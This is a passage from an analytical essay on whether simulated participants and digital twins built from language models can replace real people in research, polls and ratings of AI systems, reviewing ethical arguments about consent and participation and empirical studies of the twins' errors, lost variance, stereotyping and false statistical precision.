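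One argument against replacing human participants with models rests on the values of representation, inclusion and understanding. Representation means acting in people's interests and responding to them when their views change. Inclusion means giving them power over the process. A human participant can withhold her data, leave the study, complain, or report unethical treatment to a regulator or a newspaper. If a model takes her place, the developers gain the control she would have had, and there is no participant to report them.

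To understand participants, a researcher must be able to imagine being in their position. Agnew and colleagues illustrate this with a researcher comparing two website designs. An alien appears in her laboratory, nudges the mouse and registers a 2 on a seven-point preference scale. She can't count this as a preference because she has no idea what the movement meant to the alien. A language model is less foreign than the alien because it learned from human writing, but Agnew and colleagues think it is still too foreign to replace a participant.

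A perfect model would probably resolve some of the three conflicts. If a twin's answers had matched the teacher's on every question for years, a researcher could interpret a 2 from the twin as she would a 2 from the teacher. Regular new interviews could also keep the twin up to date with the teacher's views. The conflict over inclusion would remain, because even perfect accuracy would not give the teacher back her power to refuse.

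Interviews with researchers who tried simulated participants lead to a similar conclusion. Between March and June 2024, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024), in *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, recruited 19 qualitative researchers, who learn about people mainly through close conversation and observation. They asked each to bring a transcript from one of their recent studies, on subjects such as gig work or older adults' use of assistive technology. The researchers described a participant to a language model and then interviewed the model as if it were that person.

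The researchers were at first surprised that the models produced stories much like the ones their participants had told. After several more questions they noticed differences, and they later identified six basic limitations. The answers felt intangible, and it was unclear whose position they expressed. The researcher's own perspective had more influence on the result. Participants lost their agency and the chance to consent, and communities' views could disappear. The practice might also discredit qualitative research as a whole.

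These interviews are weak evidence about how good a stand-in could become. The researchers knew they were talking to a model, they had given it only a short description, and their profession was at stake. A twin made from a long interview might well give more tangible answers. The point about consent doesn't depend on the quality of the answers, though, since a participant who never hears of the study can't agree to it or withdraw. Kapania and colleagues add that the people whose writing trained the model have little say in how researchers use it and gain little from it.

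### What taking part adds to a correct result

Anyone who rejects even a perfect stand-in has to explain what a person adds by taking part if the result stays the same. Lazar and Manuali offer an explanation in their account of democracy, which lists six values that democratic institutions serve. Three are valuable whatever the institutions decide: citizens have equal standing, they authorise the people who exercise power over them, and they live better lives by taking part in politics. Democracy also helps opponents live together, lets people change their minds by dealing with one another, and uses knowledge spread across many people.

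When people who disagree have to live together, a procedure can give the group the right to decide in a way that being correct cannot. Someone can have a reason to go along with a decision without having a reason to believe it is right. Suppose Ana comes home in time to vote on the AI heating system, and her four neighbours outvote her. Telling her that the decision is correct would be pointless, because that is what she disputes. The vote gives her a reason to accept the decision even while she thinks it is a mistake, and that reason holds whether or not her neighbours are right. She had the same say as everyone else, she could see how the votes produced the result, and she can try to reverse it next winter.

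Lazar and Manuali conclude that procedures for settling conflicts must be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. A majority vote meets these conditions if the constitution also protects basic rights and permanent minorities. Using a language model to combine everyone's opinions into one statement does not meet them. Nobody can inspect or reliably repeat the process, so people disappointed by the outcome have little reason to accept it.

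Now suppose Ana stays away and her twin, which predicts her judgments perfectly, votes against the system. The count is 4 to 1, as it would have been with her there. If the neighbours publish how each person voted, she can check that the twin voted correctly. But she has still lost the chance to persuade someone or be persuaded. Lazar and Manuali make this criticism of Jarrett and colleagues' system and others like it, which predict people's judgments from what they have already said. Asking people again in several rounds would keep the predictions up to date, but it would not replace hearing an opponent out and changing one's mind as a result.

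How much Ana loses depends on the procedure. A perfect twin takes away little more than the act of voting if the neighbours vote by post without discussion, but much more if they spend an evening arguing. The argument from participation is therefore weakest against stand-ins where people already participate least, as is usually the case when they rate an AI system. Someone who clicks a thumbs-up doesn't choose the question, hear other users' reasons or learn what the developers did with the answer. By the standards of Agnew and colleagues, that person was hardly participating. Anyone who rejects simulated ratings on this ground should also want developers to let real users do more than click a button.

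Lazar and Manuali also limit their conclusions. They think democratic values matter much more when a state coerces people than when a company chooses conversational rules for a chatbot, and they see little harm in using models to help the public design chatbots. They still think AI representatives in politics are probably a bad idea, but they concede that a good one could follow a voter's preferences more faithfully than many politicians do, and that the experiment is worth running. An AI system that manages people's days, as the teacher's does, falls between these cases because it has no legal power over anyone but can change a life more than a chatbot's tone can.

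The teacher's case also differs from Ana's because it involves no vote and no losing side. The reason to ask her is closer to the reason a surgeon asks a patient. Even a surgeon who knows for certain that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask if the patient is awake, because the decision belongs to the patient. The verdict on the teacher's year belongs to her in the same way.

### People whom refusal leaves out

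Refusing to use simulated people is easiest to defend when the real person can be asked. If she can't be, the developers' own guess about her judgment would involve her no more than a simulation does. Similarly, when a patient is unconscious, doctors and relatives try to work out what she would have chosen, and few people think they should refuse to try.

Some research questions could harm the people who are asked them, which is one reason to simulate participants instead. One proposal that Agnew and colleagues reviewed gives the example of testing what to say to a suicidal person. Agnew and colleagues acknowledge that the practical flaws of current models don't defeat this reason, although they think simulation's conflict with participants' interests and power still weakens it. Matt Hodgkinson, a council member of the Committee on Publication Ethics, told Scientific American that such studies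 would be extremely risky. The model's answers might differ from those of real patients and lead to bad treatments or policies.

Agnew and colleagues are also wary of using simulation to remedy exclusion. Communities that researchers have long ignored or exploited gain no power when a developer simulates them, and the simulation can make involving them seem less urgent. If some people would rather not take part, developers should find that out by asking them. Agnew and colleagues do not rule out substitution permanently, and they describe a version in which participants help set the agenda, check whether their substitutes represent them, and can complain and seek redress. The teacher could do all of this for her twin, but people the developers can't reach could not.

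For those people, the argument from participation allows developers to use models to look for possible problems, but not to obtain consent. If standing comes from taking part, a model can't give it to someone who is absent, and developers shouldn't treat the approval of simulated people as that group's approval. But an objection can be worth investigating whoever or whatever raises it. Suppose that simulated users in their eighties keep failing to cancel a subscription that an assistant has sold them. The developers then have good reason to find some real people in their eighties and watch them try. If the simulated users have no trouble, the developers have learned much less, because models tend to miss unusual reactions.

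## How closely models reproduce the people they are built from

A developer who relies on simulated users needs to know how often they are wrong, and about whom. That depends on whether the model has to match a group's average answer, the spread of answers within the group, or one particular person's answer. A model can get the average exactly right and still be wrong about most of the people in the group.

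### Averages, spreads and individuals

Digital twins can match a group's overall opinion while misrepresenting many of the people in it. Suppose 100 people have each used an assistant for a year, and 50 approve of it and 50 don't. If each person's twin answers by tossing a coin, about 50 twins will approve, so the total will be about right. But the coin tosses are unrelated to the people's opinions, so about 25 of the people who approve and 25 of those who disapprove will have twins that give the opposite answer.

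More generally, if a proportion *p* of people approve, and each twin approves at random with probability *p*, the expected proportion of twins that agree with their own person is

p² + (1 − p)².

If simulated twins approve at the same rate as the real people but their answers are assigned at random, they match their counterparts 50% of the time when opinion is evenly split and 82% of the time when nine in ten people approve. A high match rate can therefore reflect little more than agreement among the people. In the second case, the developer could raise the match rate to 90% by making every twin approve, but the simulation would then show 100% approval and no dissent. When a model has little information about individuals, giving everyone the most common answer produces the most matches but describes the group poorly.

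Ratings on a scale make it easier to see the difference between average and spread. If half of 100 people rate the assistant 2 out of 10 and the other half rate it 8, the average is 5 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 3.

| How the twins answer | Average | Standard deviation | Twins that match their person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every twin answers 5 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Each twin answers 2 or 8 at random | About 5 | About 3 | About 50% |
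| Every twin gives the opposite of its person's rating | 5 | 3 | 0% |
| Every twin gives its person's rating | 5 | 3 | 100% |

If 34% of people approve of something and 46% of their simulated twins do, at least 12% of the twins must disagree with their own person. But even if the two totals were equal, individual twins could still disagree with the people they are built from.

A court that wants to know how an ordinary consumer reads a label mostly needs the average reading. A researcher who wants to know whether a protest will spread also needs to know how much people differ. The developers of the retired teacher's AI assistant need her own answer, which is the hardest of the three to get right.

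### Twins of a polling panel

In September 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers? Not Really*. Pew regularly surveys a panel of randomly selected American adults. For three of these surveys, its researchers built a digital twin of each panelist who took part. There were 6,700 participants in January, 3,398 in March and 4,981 in April.

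Pew Research Center built each twin from a panelist's age, race, income, county, religious attendance, voting record and other background facts, plus 71 answers from a 2025 survey of political values, including one about whether more AI in daily life is good or bad for society. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, wrote a short reflection on each person from the viewpoint of a social scientist, to draw out the implications of the raw answers. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, then filled in the questionnaire as that person, one question at a time, with the earlier answers included in each prompt. The twins took the March and April surveys within days of the panelists, and the January survey some weeks later.

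Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' results differed from the panelists' by an average of 12 percentage points. On about 28% of the questions the average difference was more than 15 points. The errors were larger within most groups than for the public as a whole:

| Group | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All adults | 12.4 |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 16.1 |
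| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 13.6 |
| White adults | 12.5 |
| Asian adults | 13.5 |
| Hispanic adults | 13.9 |
| Black adults | 15.1 |

Some of the extra error for small groups may be noise in the human survey, because fewer people in those groups answered. Small samples can't explain the error for Republicans, who are a large group and had the highest error. The total can be more accurate than either party's figure because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. One question asked whether the war with Iran would leave the Iranian people worse off. The twins overstated the share who thought so by 38 points among Democrats and understated it by 4 points among Republicans, which made the total 19 points too high.

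On abortion, the twins nearly matched the panelists' overall balance of opinion but badly understated its spread. Among panelists, 60% said abortion should be legal in all or most cases, compared with 62% of twins. But 23% of panelists said it should be legal in *all* cases and 11% said it should be illegal in all cases, compared with 13% and 0% of twins. The twins' answers were less varied throughout the three surveys. Pew Research Center reports that 47% of the questions had at least one answer that no twin chose, whereas the panelists as a group used every answer to every question.

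The tendency to give everyone in a group the group's most likely answer may explain part of this loss. In the survey, 58% of real Republicans viewed Israel favourably. A model that picks the most likely answer for each of them separately would give nearly all their twins a favourable view, and 95% of the twins had one. But the same tendency can't explain why 97% of Hispanic twins were at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup, because only 43% of Hispanic panelists were. The model seems to have relied on a stereotype, and at least 54% of the Hispanic twins must have answered differently from the people they were built from.

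The twins also missed a change in opinion. Approval of President Trump among American adults fell from 37% in January to 34% in April, while the twins' approval was 46% both times. Pew Research Center last measured a figure that high in February 2025. Democratic twins were close to real Democrats, but 88% of Republican twins approved in both surveys, while approval among real Republicans fell from 72% to 69%. Such errors were especially common when events had happened after the model's training data ended. But the average error was also 12 points on the more than 120 questions that had appeared in earlier surveys, even though plenty of past results existed for them.

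The twins also showed much less ignorance and indecision than the panelists. In Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026), twins chose "not sure" on opinion questions 4% of the time, compared with 16% for panelists, even though the instructions told the model that a realistic person might not know about a topic. On 13 factual questions, the twins were right about 80% of the time, compared with about half the time for people. A quarter of the panelists had heard a lot about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems, and another quarter had heard nothing at all, but 94% of the twins had heard "a little".

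Simulated survey results can depend heavily on the model used. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.1 on the January survey. Their average errors were similar, at 11.4 and 13.3 points, but Opus favoured middle options and GPT favoured extreme ones. Among panelists, 69% were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 70% in the Opus simulation and 100% in the GPT simulation. On whether most big problems have clear solutions, however, GPT came within a point of the panelists' 56%, while Opus was 31 points too low. A developer who chose between the models by their accuracy on the first question would therefore have chosen the less accurate one for the second.

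These results may understate what models can do. The researchers knew that asking a model to estimate a group's total directly is usually more accurate than adding up individual twins, but they used twins to see who and what the model got wrong. The study also used models from early 2026 or before, and stronger ones now exist.

### What a long interview adds

The best-known favourable result comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,052 American adults, and an AI interviewer spoke with each for about two hours about their life story and views on society. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey (a long-running American survey of attitudes), took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks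 later, they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers then gave a language model each person's interview transcript and asked it to answer as that person.

The early version of this work became known for a figure of 85%, which is easy to misread. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, the model did not get 85% of the answers right. The figure is a ratio:

normalised accuracy = (how often the model gives the person's answer) / (how often the person gives the same answer two weeks later).

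The reasoning behind the ratio is sound. People's answers to surveys are unstable, and it would be unfair to fault a model for missing an answer that the person herself didn't repeat. But the ratio hides how much a model can score without any information about the person. Park and colleagues have since revised their paper and rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than those in the polling study. Their raw results on the General Social Survey make it possible to calculate both figures:

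| Method | Matches the person's answer | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Give everyone the sample's commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Treating all participants as the same person is therefore enough to reach 75% on the normalised scale. The range from 59.3% to 79.5%, about 20 points, is more informative. Demographic facts moved the model about one point up this range, the interview ten, and the interview combined with survey answers more than 13. That last gain is about two-thirds of the way from treating everyone as the same person to reproducing an individual, which is a good result and much better than any description by age, race and party achieved.

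A score of 100% on this scale does not mean that a model reproduces a person perfectly. Someone who would answer yes to a question nine times out of ten will agree with herself 82% of the time across two independent answers, because both will be yes 81% of the time and both will be no 1% of the time. A model that always answered yes for her would agree with her 90% of the time and score 110% (90 divided by 82). Her consistency is a useful benchmark, but a model could reach it and still miss things about her, such as the fact that she sometimes answers no.

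The interviews also made the simulated sample look more like the real one. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions that earlier research had found, including wrong averages, too little variation and exaggerated effects in experiments. Using interviews and survey answers together, instead of demographic descriptions, cut seven of the eight roughly in half.

The eighth was in the economic games, where simulated players stayed too close to the choice that earns the most money. The extra information didn't help there. The average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers, while people's own choices differed by 0.21 between the two sittings. But for personality, the extra information raised the correlation with people's own scores from 0.73 to 0.86. People's answers about themselves seem to predict their other answers better than they predict what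 people do when it costs them money.

### The same people, some time later

In that study, the interview and the survey took place close together in time. A twin that scores an AI system may have to rely on answers the person gave a year or more earlier. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to this, using a Dutch panel that has surveyed the same households repeatedly. They built twins from answers people gave before 2023 and compared the twins' answers with those the same people gave later. For each of two tasks, they sampled 500 people and used three models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

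On the panel's regular questionnaires, personal information made the twins much more accurate about the group but only slightly more accurate about its individual members. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of people's answers when it had no information about anyone. It matched 53.1% when it had each person's background, a summary of their earlier answers and the most relevant of those answers in full. The same information reduced the distance between the real and simulated distributions of answers by more than 40%, from 0.53 to 0.31, on a measure where zero means the distributions are identical.

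Jia and colleagues also clustered the real people by their answers, did the same for the twins, and checked whether the two sets of clusters grouped the same people together. For almost every combination of model and information, the agreement was close to zero, the level expected by chance. The best result was 0.13, on a scale where 1 means identical clusters. A researcher who used the twins to identify types of user would therefore have found types that didn't match those among the real people.

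The match rates here are lower than in the American study, but the two aren't directly comparable because the questions differed, the twins weren't built from two-hour interviews, and more time passed. The pattern of errors is more useful than the match rates. The twins did best on questions where most people agree and on people whose answers were common. They did worst on subjective questions, on rare answers, and in subjects that depend on lived experience or on how people assess themselves. The American pollsters found a similar weakness when they asked about trouble falling asleep. 77% of their twins answered "some days", compared with 36% of people.

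Asking the retired teacher how her year went raises most of these difficulties. The question is subjective and about her own experience, and if she has come to enjoy an empty calendar after asking for a full one, her answer may well be rare. Her long interview would help a model predict her answer, but on the evidence so far, it would help least with this kind of question.

### Groups described from outside

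When a model has no interview to work from, developers usually describe a person by group, such as a 70-year-old woman without a degree. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models' answers with those of real groups in ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, covering health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than the survey's average answer applied to every group.

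The models were also less accurate about people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and about racial and ethnic minorities. On some questions about access to services and other lived experience, they erased real differences between groups, but they also exaggerated differences by education, sex and race compared with the surveys. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question.

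*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for less capable models. Two freely downloadable models were given descriptions of Americans and answered the World Values Survey as those people, producing more than 70,000 answers. Adding the descriptions did not clearly improve the answers overall and often made them worse. Results for most questions hardly changed, and the answers that got worse were mostly on a few questions and for groups with few members in the data.

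*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a different design, in which a language model adjusts a conventional statistical estimate. This system got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model alone. On questions held back from its training, though from families of surveys it had trained on, about 4.5% of a group's answers would have had to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.6% for a method that relied on the national result. So detail about groups can improve on the average when real survey data constrain the model. On new questions, however, two comparison systems that depend on a commercial provider's model did better, at 3.7% and 3.3%.

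Jia and colleagues found no large differences in accuracy by sex, age or type of household. They didn't compare accuracy by education, income or ethnicity, where Ratto found the gaps, so the two findings don't conflict. A developer who wants to know whether a silicon sample is equally accurate for everyone has to check the groups it is most likely to represent poorly, and the usual breakdown by age and sex can miss them.

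### Opinions that fit together too well

A model could match the overall split on every question and still misrepresent the population. If half of all users want an assistant to act without asking first, half want it to remember personal details, and the two opinions are unrelated, then a quarter want both, a quarter want neither, and half want exactly one. A simulation in which half the users want both and half want neither would still split 50-50 on each question, but it would leave out the half of real users who want only one.

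Political scientists call this kind of connection between opinions *constraint*. One measure of it is how much of the variation in people's answers a single underlying dimension can account for. With two questions whose answers have a positive correlation *r*, the share is

(1 + r) / 2.

It rises from 50%, when the opinions are unrelated, to 100%, when one opinion settles the other.

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, applied this measure and a related one to 52 attitude questions. They compared simulated people from 28 language models with the people who answered the 2024 General Social Survey. Across the models, the simulated people's opinions were much more tightly connected than real people's. Controlling for demographic traits such as those in the descriptions weakened these connections far more among simulated people than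 among real ones, which suggests that the models derived opinions largely from the descriptions. The models also exaggerated the main dimension of disagreement and missed the lesser ones. For example, people who are conservative about family life but radical about wages are fairly common, but they were rarer in the simulations.

Richer information helps here too. Park and colleagues found the same excessive order among people simulated from demographic facts. Using interview and survey answers removed 64% of the excess on the single-dimension measure.

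A developer who trusted the simulated users in the example would offer two assistants, one that acts freely and remembers everything and one that does neither. Both would test well with the simulated users, but half of the real users would want something else.

### Errors that would change a score

Some errors matter little when developers use a stand-in's ratings to train an AI system. The training method of Naous and colleagues compares conversations with one another, so a stand-in that rates every conversation two points too low doesn't change the training. The same error would matter if the developers had promised not to release any assistant that scored below 5. By itself, then, an average error of 12 points in a poll is weak evidence of how well the same model would rank two assistants.

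Simulated users who miss a minority's reactions can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose that 90% of users rate version A of an assistant 7 out of 10, and the other 10%, whom it harms, rate it 1, for an average of 6.4. Half the users rate version B 6 and half rate it 7, for an average of 6.5, so B should rank higher. But if the simulated users all react to A as the majority does, A scores 7 and B still scores 6.5. The developers would train the harmful version, even though the simulated ratings were right for 90% of A's users and all of B's. Errors of this kind worry people who want to protect dissenters, and the studies above found them repeatedly.

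When a user has no settled opinion, developers should conclude that they have learned nothing, or that they should ask again later. A stand-in that almost never chooses "not sure" gives them a definite rating instead, and they then train on it. Developers could reduce this false certainty by asking the model for the probability of each rating rather than a single rating, provided they also checked that the probabilities were reliable.

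The most serious error for the teacher's case is a twin that doesn't change when the person does. The twins' approval of the president stayed at 46% while the public's moved, and a twin made from an interview before the year began may likewise stay at 4 out of 10. The developers can't test for this just by comparing the twin's final rating with the teacher's, because the assistant may have influenced hers. They would do better to test twins on changes the assistant had no part in, such as retirement or a move to another town. If twins made before a move predict how people feel about their lives after it, developers have some reason to trust twins' predictions about a year with an assistant.

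There is less direct evidence about ratings of AI than about opinion surveys. Naous and colleagues' simulators agreed only loosely with real users' ratings of conversations, which are far simpler to judge than a year of someone's life. Mistakes also matter more in training than in a survey, because training can push a system toward whatever the simulated people overrate.

### Whether newer models help

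Newer models have helped less than one might expect. In 2024, Park and colleagues' agents scored about 85% on the normalised scale when built from interviews and about 70% when built from demographic facts. With Claude Opus 5.5, the scores were 87% and 76%. This comparison between two versions of a paper is rough, but it suggests a modest gain over nearly two years in which models improved greatly at other tasks. With demographic facts alone, Opus 5.5 still barely beat assigning everyone the most common answer.

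Jia and colleagues likewise found that the choice among three recent models mattered less than the kind of question and how much people differed on it. Verasight even reports that two later OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, did worse in its test than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. This is a single test, and Verasight has an interest in the result because it sells surveys of real people, but the result fits the general pattern. Even a very capable model can't deduce everything a person thinks from her age, income and party.

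Better information has made a larger difference. When Park and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B, a model anyone can download, participants' interviews and surveys, it matched 69.0% of the participants' answers. The far more powerful Opus 5.5 matched 60.4% when given demographic facts. Also training the smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions raised its score to 75.2% and removed a median of 69% of the distortions, the best result in the study. When it was trained with demographic facts instead of interviews and surveys, it matched only 62.2%.

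A simulated person can match a real person's answers fairly closely if the real person has told the developers a great deal about herself and other people have already answered the same question. Questions about a new assistant rarely meet the second condition. Nobody has yet lived with the assistant for a year, for example, so to learn what that is like, the developers would first have to ask some people who have done it.

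## Whether simulated answers can be treated as a sample of people

Suppose the developers of the AI assistant describe a year with it to 10,000 simulated users, and 46% approve. If 10,000 randomly chosen users had answered, the margin of error would be about one percentage point, and the developers could be confident that between 45% and 47% of all users approve. That margin doesn't apply to the simulated answers, even though they have the same form as survey answers, because it assumes that each answer comes from a different member of the population, and all 10,000 come from one model.

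### Where silicon samples came from

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced both the method and its name in *Out of One, Many*, using GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. They found that GPT-3's answers reflected the attitudes of many different groups, depending on the person it was told to be, whereas critics often described such a model's prejudices as a single slant. They used the term *algorithmic fidelity* for the degree to which a model reproduces the connections between people's backgrounds, ideas and attitudes.

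Argyle and colleagues proposed four criteria for deciding whether a model's answers can be treated as a sample of people. Readers should be unable to distinguish the model's answers from human ones. They should also be able to work out the described person's traits from the answer. The answer should follow naturally from the description. The answers as a whole should show the same relationships between background, opinion and behaviour as human data. Argyle and colleagues set no pass mark for any of these criteria.

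Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a short description of each participant in an earlier survey and had it list four words describing Democrats and four describing Republicans, as the participant had done. They then showed the participants' and GPT-3's lists to 2,873 people, who thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's.

People who write on the internet are not a cross-section of any country, so a model's unprompted opinions aren't either. Silicon sampling corrects for this by taking the mix of backgrounds from a representative survey and only the opinions from the model:

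P(answer) = Σ P(answer | background) × P,

where the sum runs over all backgrounds. Suppose 60% of users under 50 and 20% of older users approve of an assistant, and there are equally many of each. The correct total is 40%. If younger people wrote 90% of the text about such assistants, that text would suggest 56%. Silicon sampling restores the right mix of ages and gives 40%, provided that the model has the 60% and the 20% right. Argyle and colleagues also said that algorithmic fidelity does not mean a model can simulate a specific individual.

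In 2024 Bisbee and colleagues compared ChatGPT's simulated respondents with the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. 50+1 (2026), a website that averages American polls, reports that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced broad averages but was often wrong about how people's traits relate to their opinions. According to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the simulated answers also varied far less than real ones, and the same prompt gave different results over three months. When a pollster asks real people the same question again, any change beyond chance should come from the public, but a change in a commercial model's answers may come from an update the company made in between.

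Both studies used models that are now obsolete, but simulated answers still lack variation, as the Pew Research Center's twins showed. They are also still commonly reported as if they were a sample.

### More answers from the same model

A *sample* is a small set of people chosen from a larger population, ideally at random. If a proportion *p* of the population approves, the result from *n* randomly chosen people will typically miss *p* by the *standard error*,

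√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ),

and the margin of error in a news report is usually about twice that. Each new person brings an opinion that the pollster could not have worked out from the others. Chance errors therefore cancel more and more as the sample grows, and four times as many people halve the standard error.

Asking a model 10,000 times shows very precisely how often that model answers yes. It adds nothing about how far the model is from the public. If the model's own rate is *q*, its gap from the public is *b*, and the developers collect *k* answers, the typical error is

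√( *b*² + *q*(1 − *q*) / *k* ).

More answers shrink only the second term. Suppose that 34% of real users approve, so that the model's 46% is 12 points too high:

| Number of answers | Typical error with random people (points) | Typical error with simulated users (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 | 13.0 |
| 500 | 2.1 | 12.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 12.0 |

The margin of error on the simulated result still shrinks as more answers are collected, which makes a wrong figure look more certain. After about 66 simulated answers, an ordinary 95% confidence interval around 46% no longer reaches down to 34%. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, give an example where the true figure is 40%, the model's is 60%, and the interval misses the true figure from about 18 answers onwards.

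Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, found in practice that simulating more people barely reduced the error. They took real people's demographic records from census data and used about 15,000 survey interviews to estimate each person's party, ideology and past vote. GPT-5.4 then gave the probability of each answer to 16 political questions. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Their company, Verasight, has a commercial interest in this result, but the formula predicts the same pattern for any model with a systematic error.

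They also calculated how much error a real poll of 1,000 people would have by chance alone. The simulation came close to that level on approval of President Trump and on voting for Congress, with errors of about two points. It missed by 12.8 points on how much people had heard about an American military operation in Venezuela. Combining GPT and Claude models left the overall error almost unchanged, which suggests that models from different companies make similar mistakes.

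When pollsters make different choices about whom to contact and how to word a question, some of their errors cancel when their results are averaged. 50+1 argues that simulations' errors would not cancel in this way because simulations draw on much the same text, assumptions and earlier polls. If pollsters used simulations to adjust their surveys, and simulations were trained on those surveys, errors could pass back and forth between them without anyone asking the public again.

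Huang and colleagues estimate how many real people a model can stand in for. Their method requires questions that people have already answered. For each question, they build a slightly widened confidence interval from the first *k* simulated answers and check whether it contains the human average. They increase *k* until the intervals miss too often, and keep the largest value before that point. For 95% confidence, they allow misses on 2.5% of the questions rather than 5%, because the human averages are themselves uncertain and the check therefore detects only about half of the real misses. If the result is 60, the developers should treat the model as a sample of about 60 people, however many answers it can produce. The number holds only for new questions that resemble the old ones, so it would be hard to estimate for a year in which a new kind of assistant appears.

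### A simulated poll in the news

In March 2026, the news site Axios interviewed Olivia Walton, who founded a maternal health centre at the American think tank Heartland Forward. Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026) cited findings by the company Aaru that most people trust their own doctors and nurses. Aaru had simulated those people, which Axios did not mention at first. Axios later added an editor's note and described Aaru as an AI simulation research firm. Whether publishers have a duty to disclose that respondents were simulated is a separate question from whether the figures were reliable.

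Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) reports trust in physicians at 52.6% and in nurses at 52.1%. Either majority would disappear if its figure were three points too high, and the simulations that Morris and colleagues tested were off by more than six points on average. Nobody had shown that the poll's figures were as precise as their decimal places suggest.

The document also states that nearly 60% of respondents report complications in pregnancy or childbirth, either their own or those of someone close to them. No simulated respondent has been pregnant or knows anyone who has, so the figure is at best an estimate of how many Americans would report such an experience. Heartland Forward also presents the mistake about sample size as an advantage when it says that traditional polling uses a small dataset to understand a large population, and that Aaru expands that dataset dramatically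 by simulating thousands of individuals.

Axios' *Poll* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,001 registered voters, commissioned by the same Heartland Forward project, with a margin of error of three points. At first, 77% said maternal health in America needs to improve. After reading some facts about it, 86% did, and the increase was 21 points among Republican women. The two surveys used different questions, so the second can't confirm or refute the first. But the pollster observed how voters reacted to the facts, while Aaru could only have predicted their reactions.

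### Measurement and forecast

Defenders of simulation can reply that real polls are partly predictions too. Leif Weatherby and Benjamin Recht, who strongly oppose silicon sampling, describe how polls depend on pollsters' assumptions in a New York Times essay, reprinted in The Straits Times as *It's called 'silicon sampling' and it's going to ruin public opinion polling*. Few people answer pollsters, and those who do aren't typical. If 80% of them are Republicans and the pollster thinks the country is evenly split, the pollster counts each Democrat's answer more heavily. In 2016, Nate Cohn of the New York Times gave five pollsters the same raw data, and their results differed by as much as five points.

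Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes measuring something that exists from forecasting something that hasn't happened yet. He sees nothing wrong with using a model to forecast an election, since one can predict a ballot count without talking to voters. Measuring public opinion is different because it is supposed to record what people think now. Recht doubts that researchers have ever settled what that means, and he asks why anyone should trust an online panel's answers over a model's.

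His doubt weakens the claims of ordinary polls, but it doesn't make simulations equivalent to polls. In a weighted poll, the pollster uses a model to set how much each answer counts, but the answers still come from people, who can react today to a scandal that broke yesterday. In *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026), Fintan Smith, who co-founded a polling company, makes this point with the example of party leaders who dress up as chickens and hit people in the face. He doesn't think a language model would have any basis for predicting how voters would react.

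Simulations might still be good forecasts, and the 2026 elections provided a fair test of that. Verasight created 1,000 simulated voters for each of 14 states with a competitive Senate race, using GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model. It fixed the forecasts five weeks before the election, so the model could not have learned the results in training. Verasight then compared the forecasts, and polling averages from the same day, with preliminary returns:

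| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the gap between the parties (points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Winners predicted, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The polls did slightly better and leaned the same way. Without that average lean, the typical errors would have been about 6.0 and 5.1 points. Fourteen races on one day are also weaker evidence than fourteen independent races, because one national misjudgment affects them all. The simulated voters reproduced the direction of most differences between groups but understated their size. They were least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, who are harder to predict from party loyalty.

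Language models' accuracy in forecasting experiments is similarly mixed. Recht mentions new work by Eva Vivalt in which models predicted the results of randomised trials with surprising accuracy. But Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe a comparison with 156 published studies in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people. A developer who tested new features on simulated users might therefore find many improvements that real users would never notice.

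A forecast of how many users approve of an assistant can be checked only against what users say when asked, because there is no later count like the ballot count for an election. This kind of forecasting therefore depends on asking users from time to time.

### Why a high correlation is not enough

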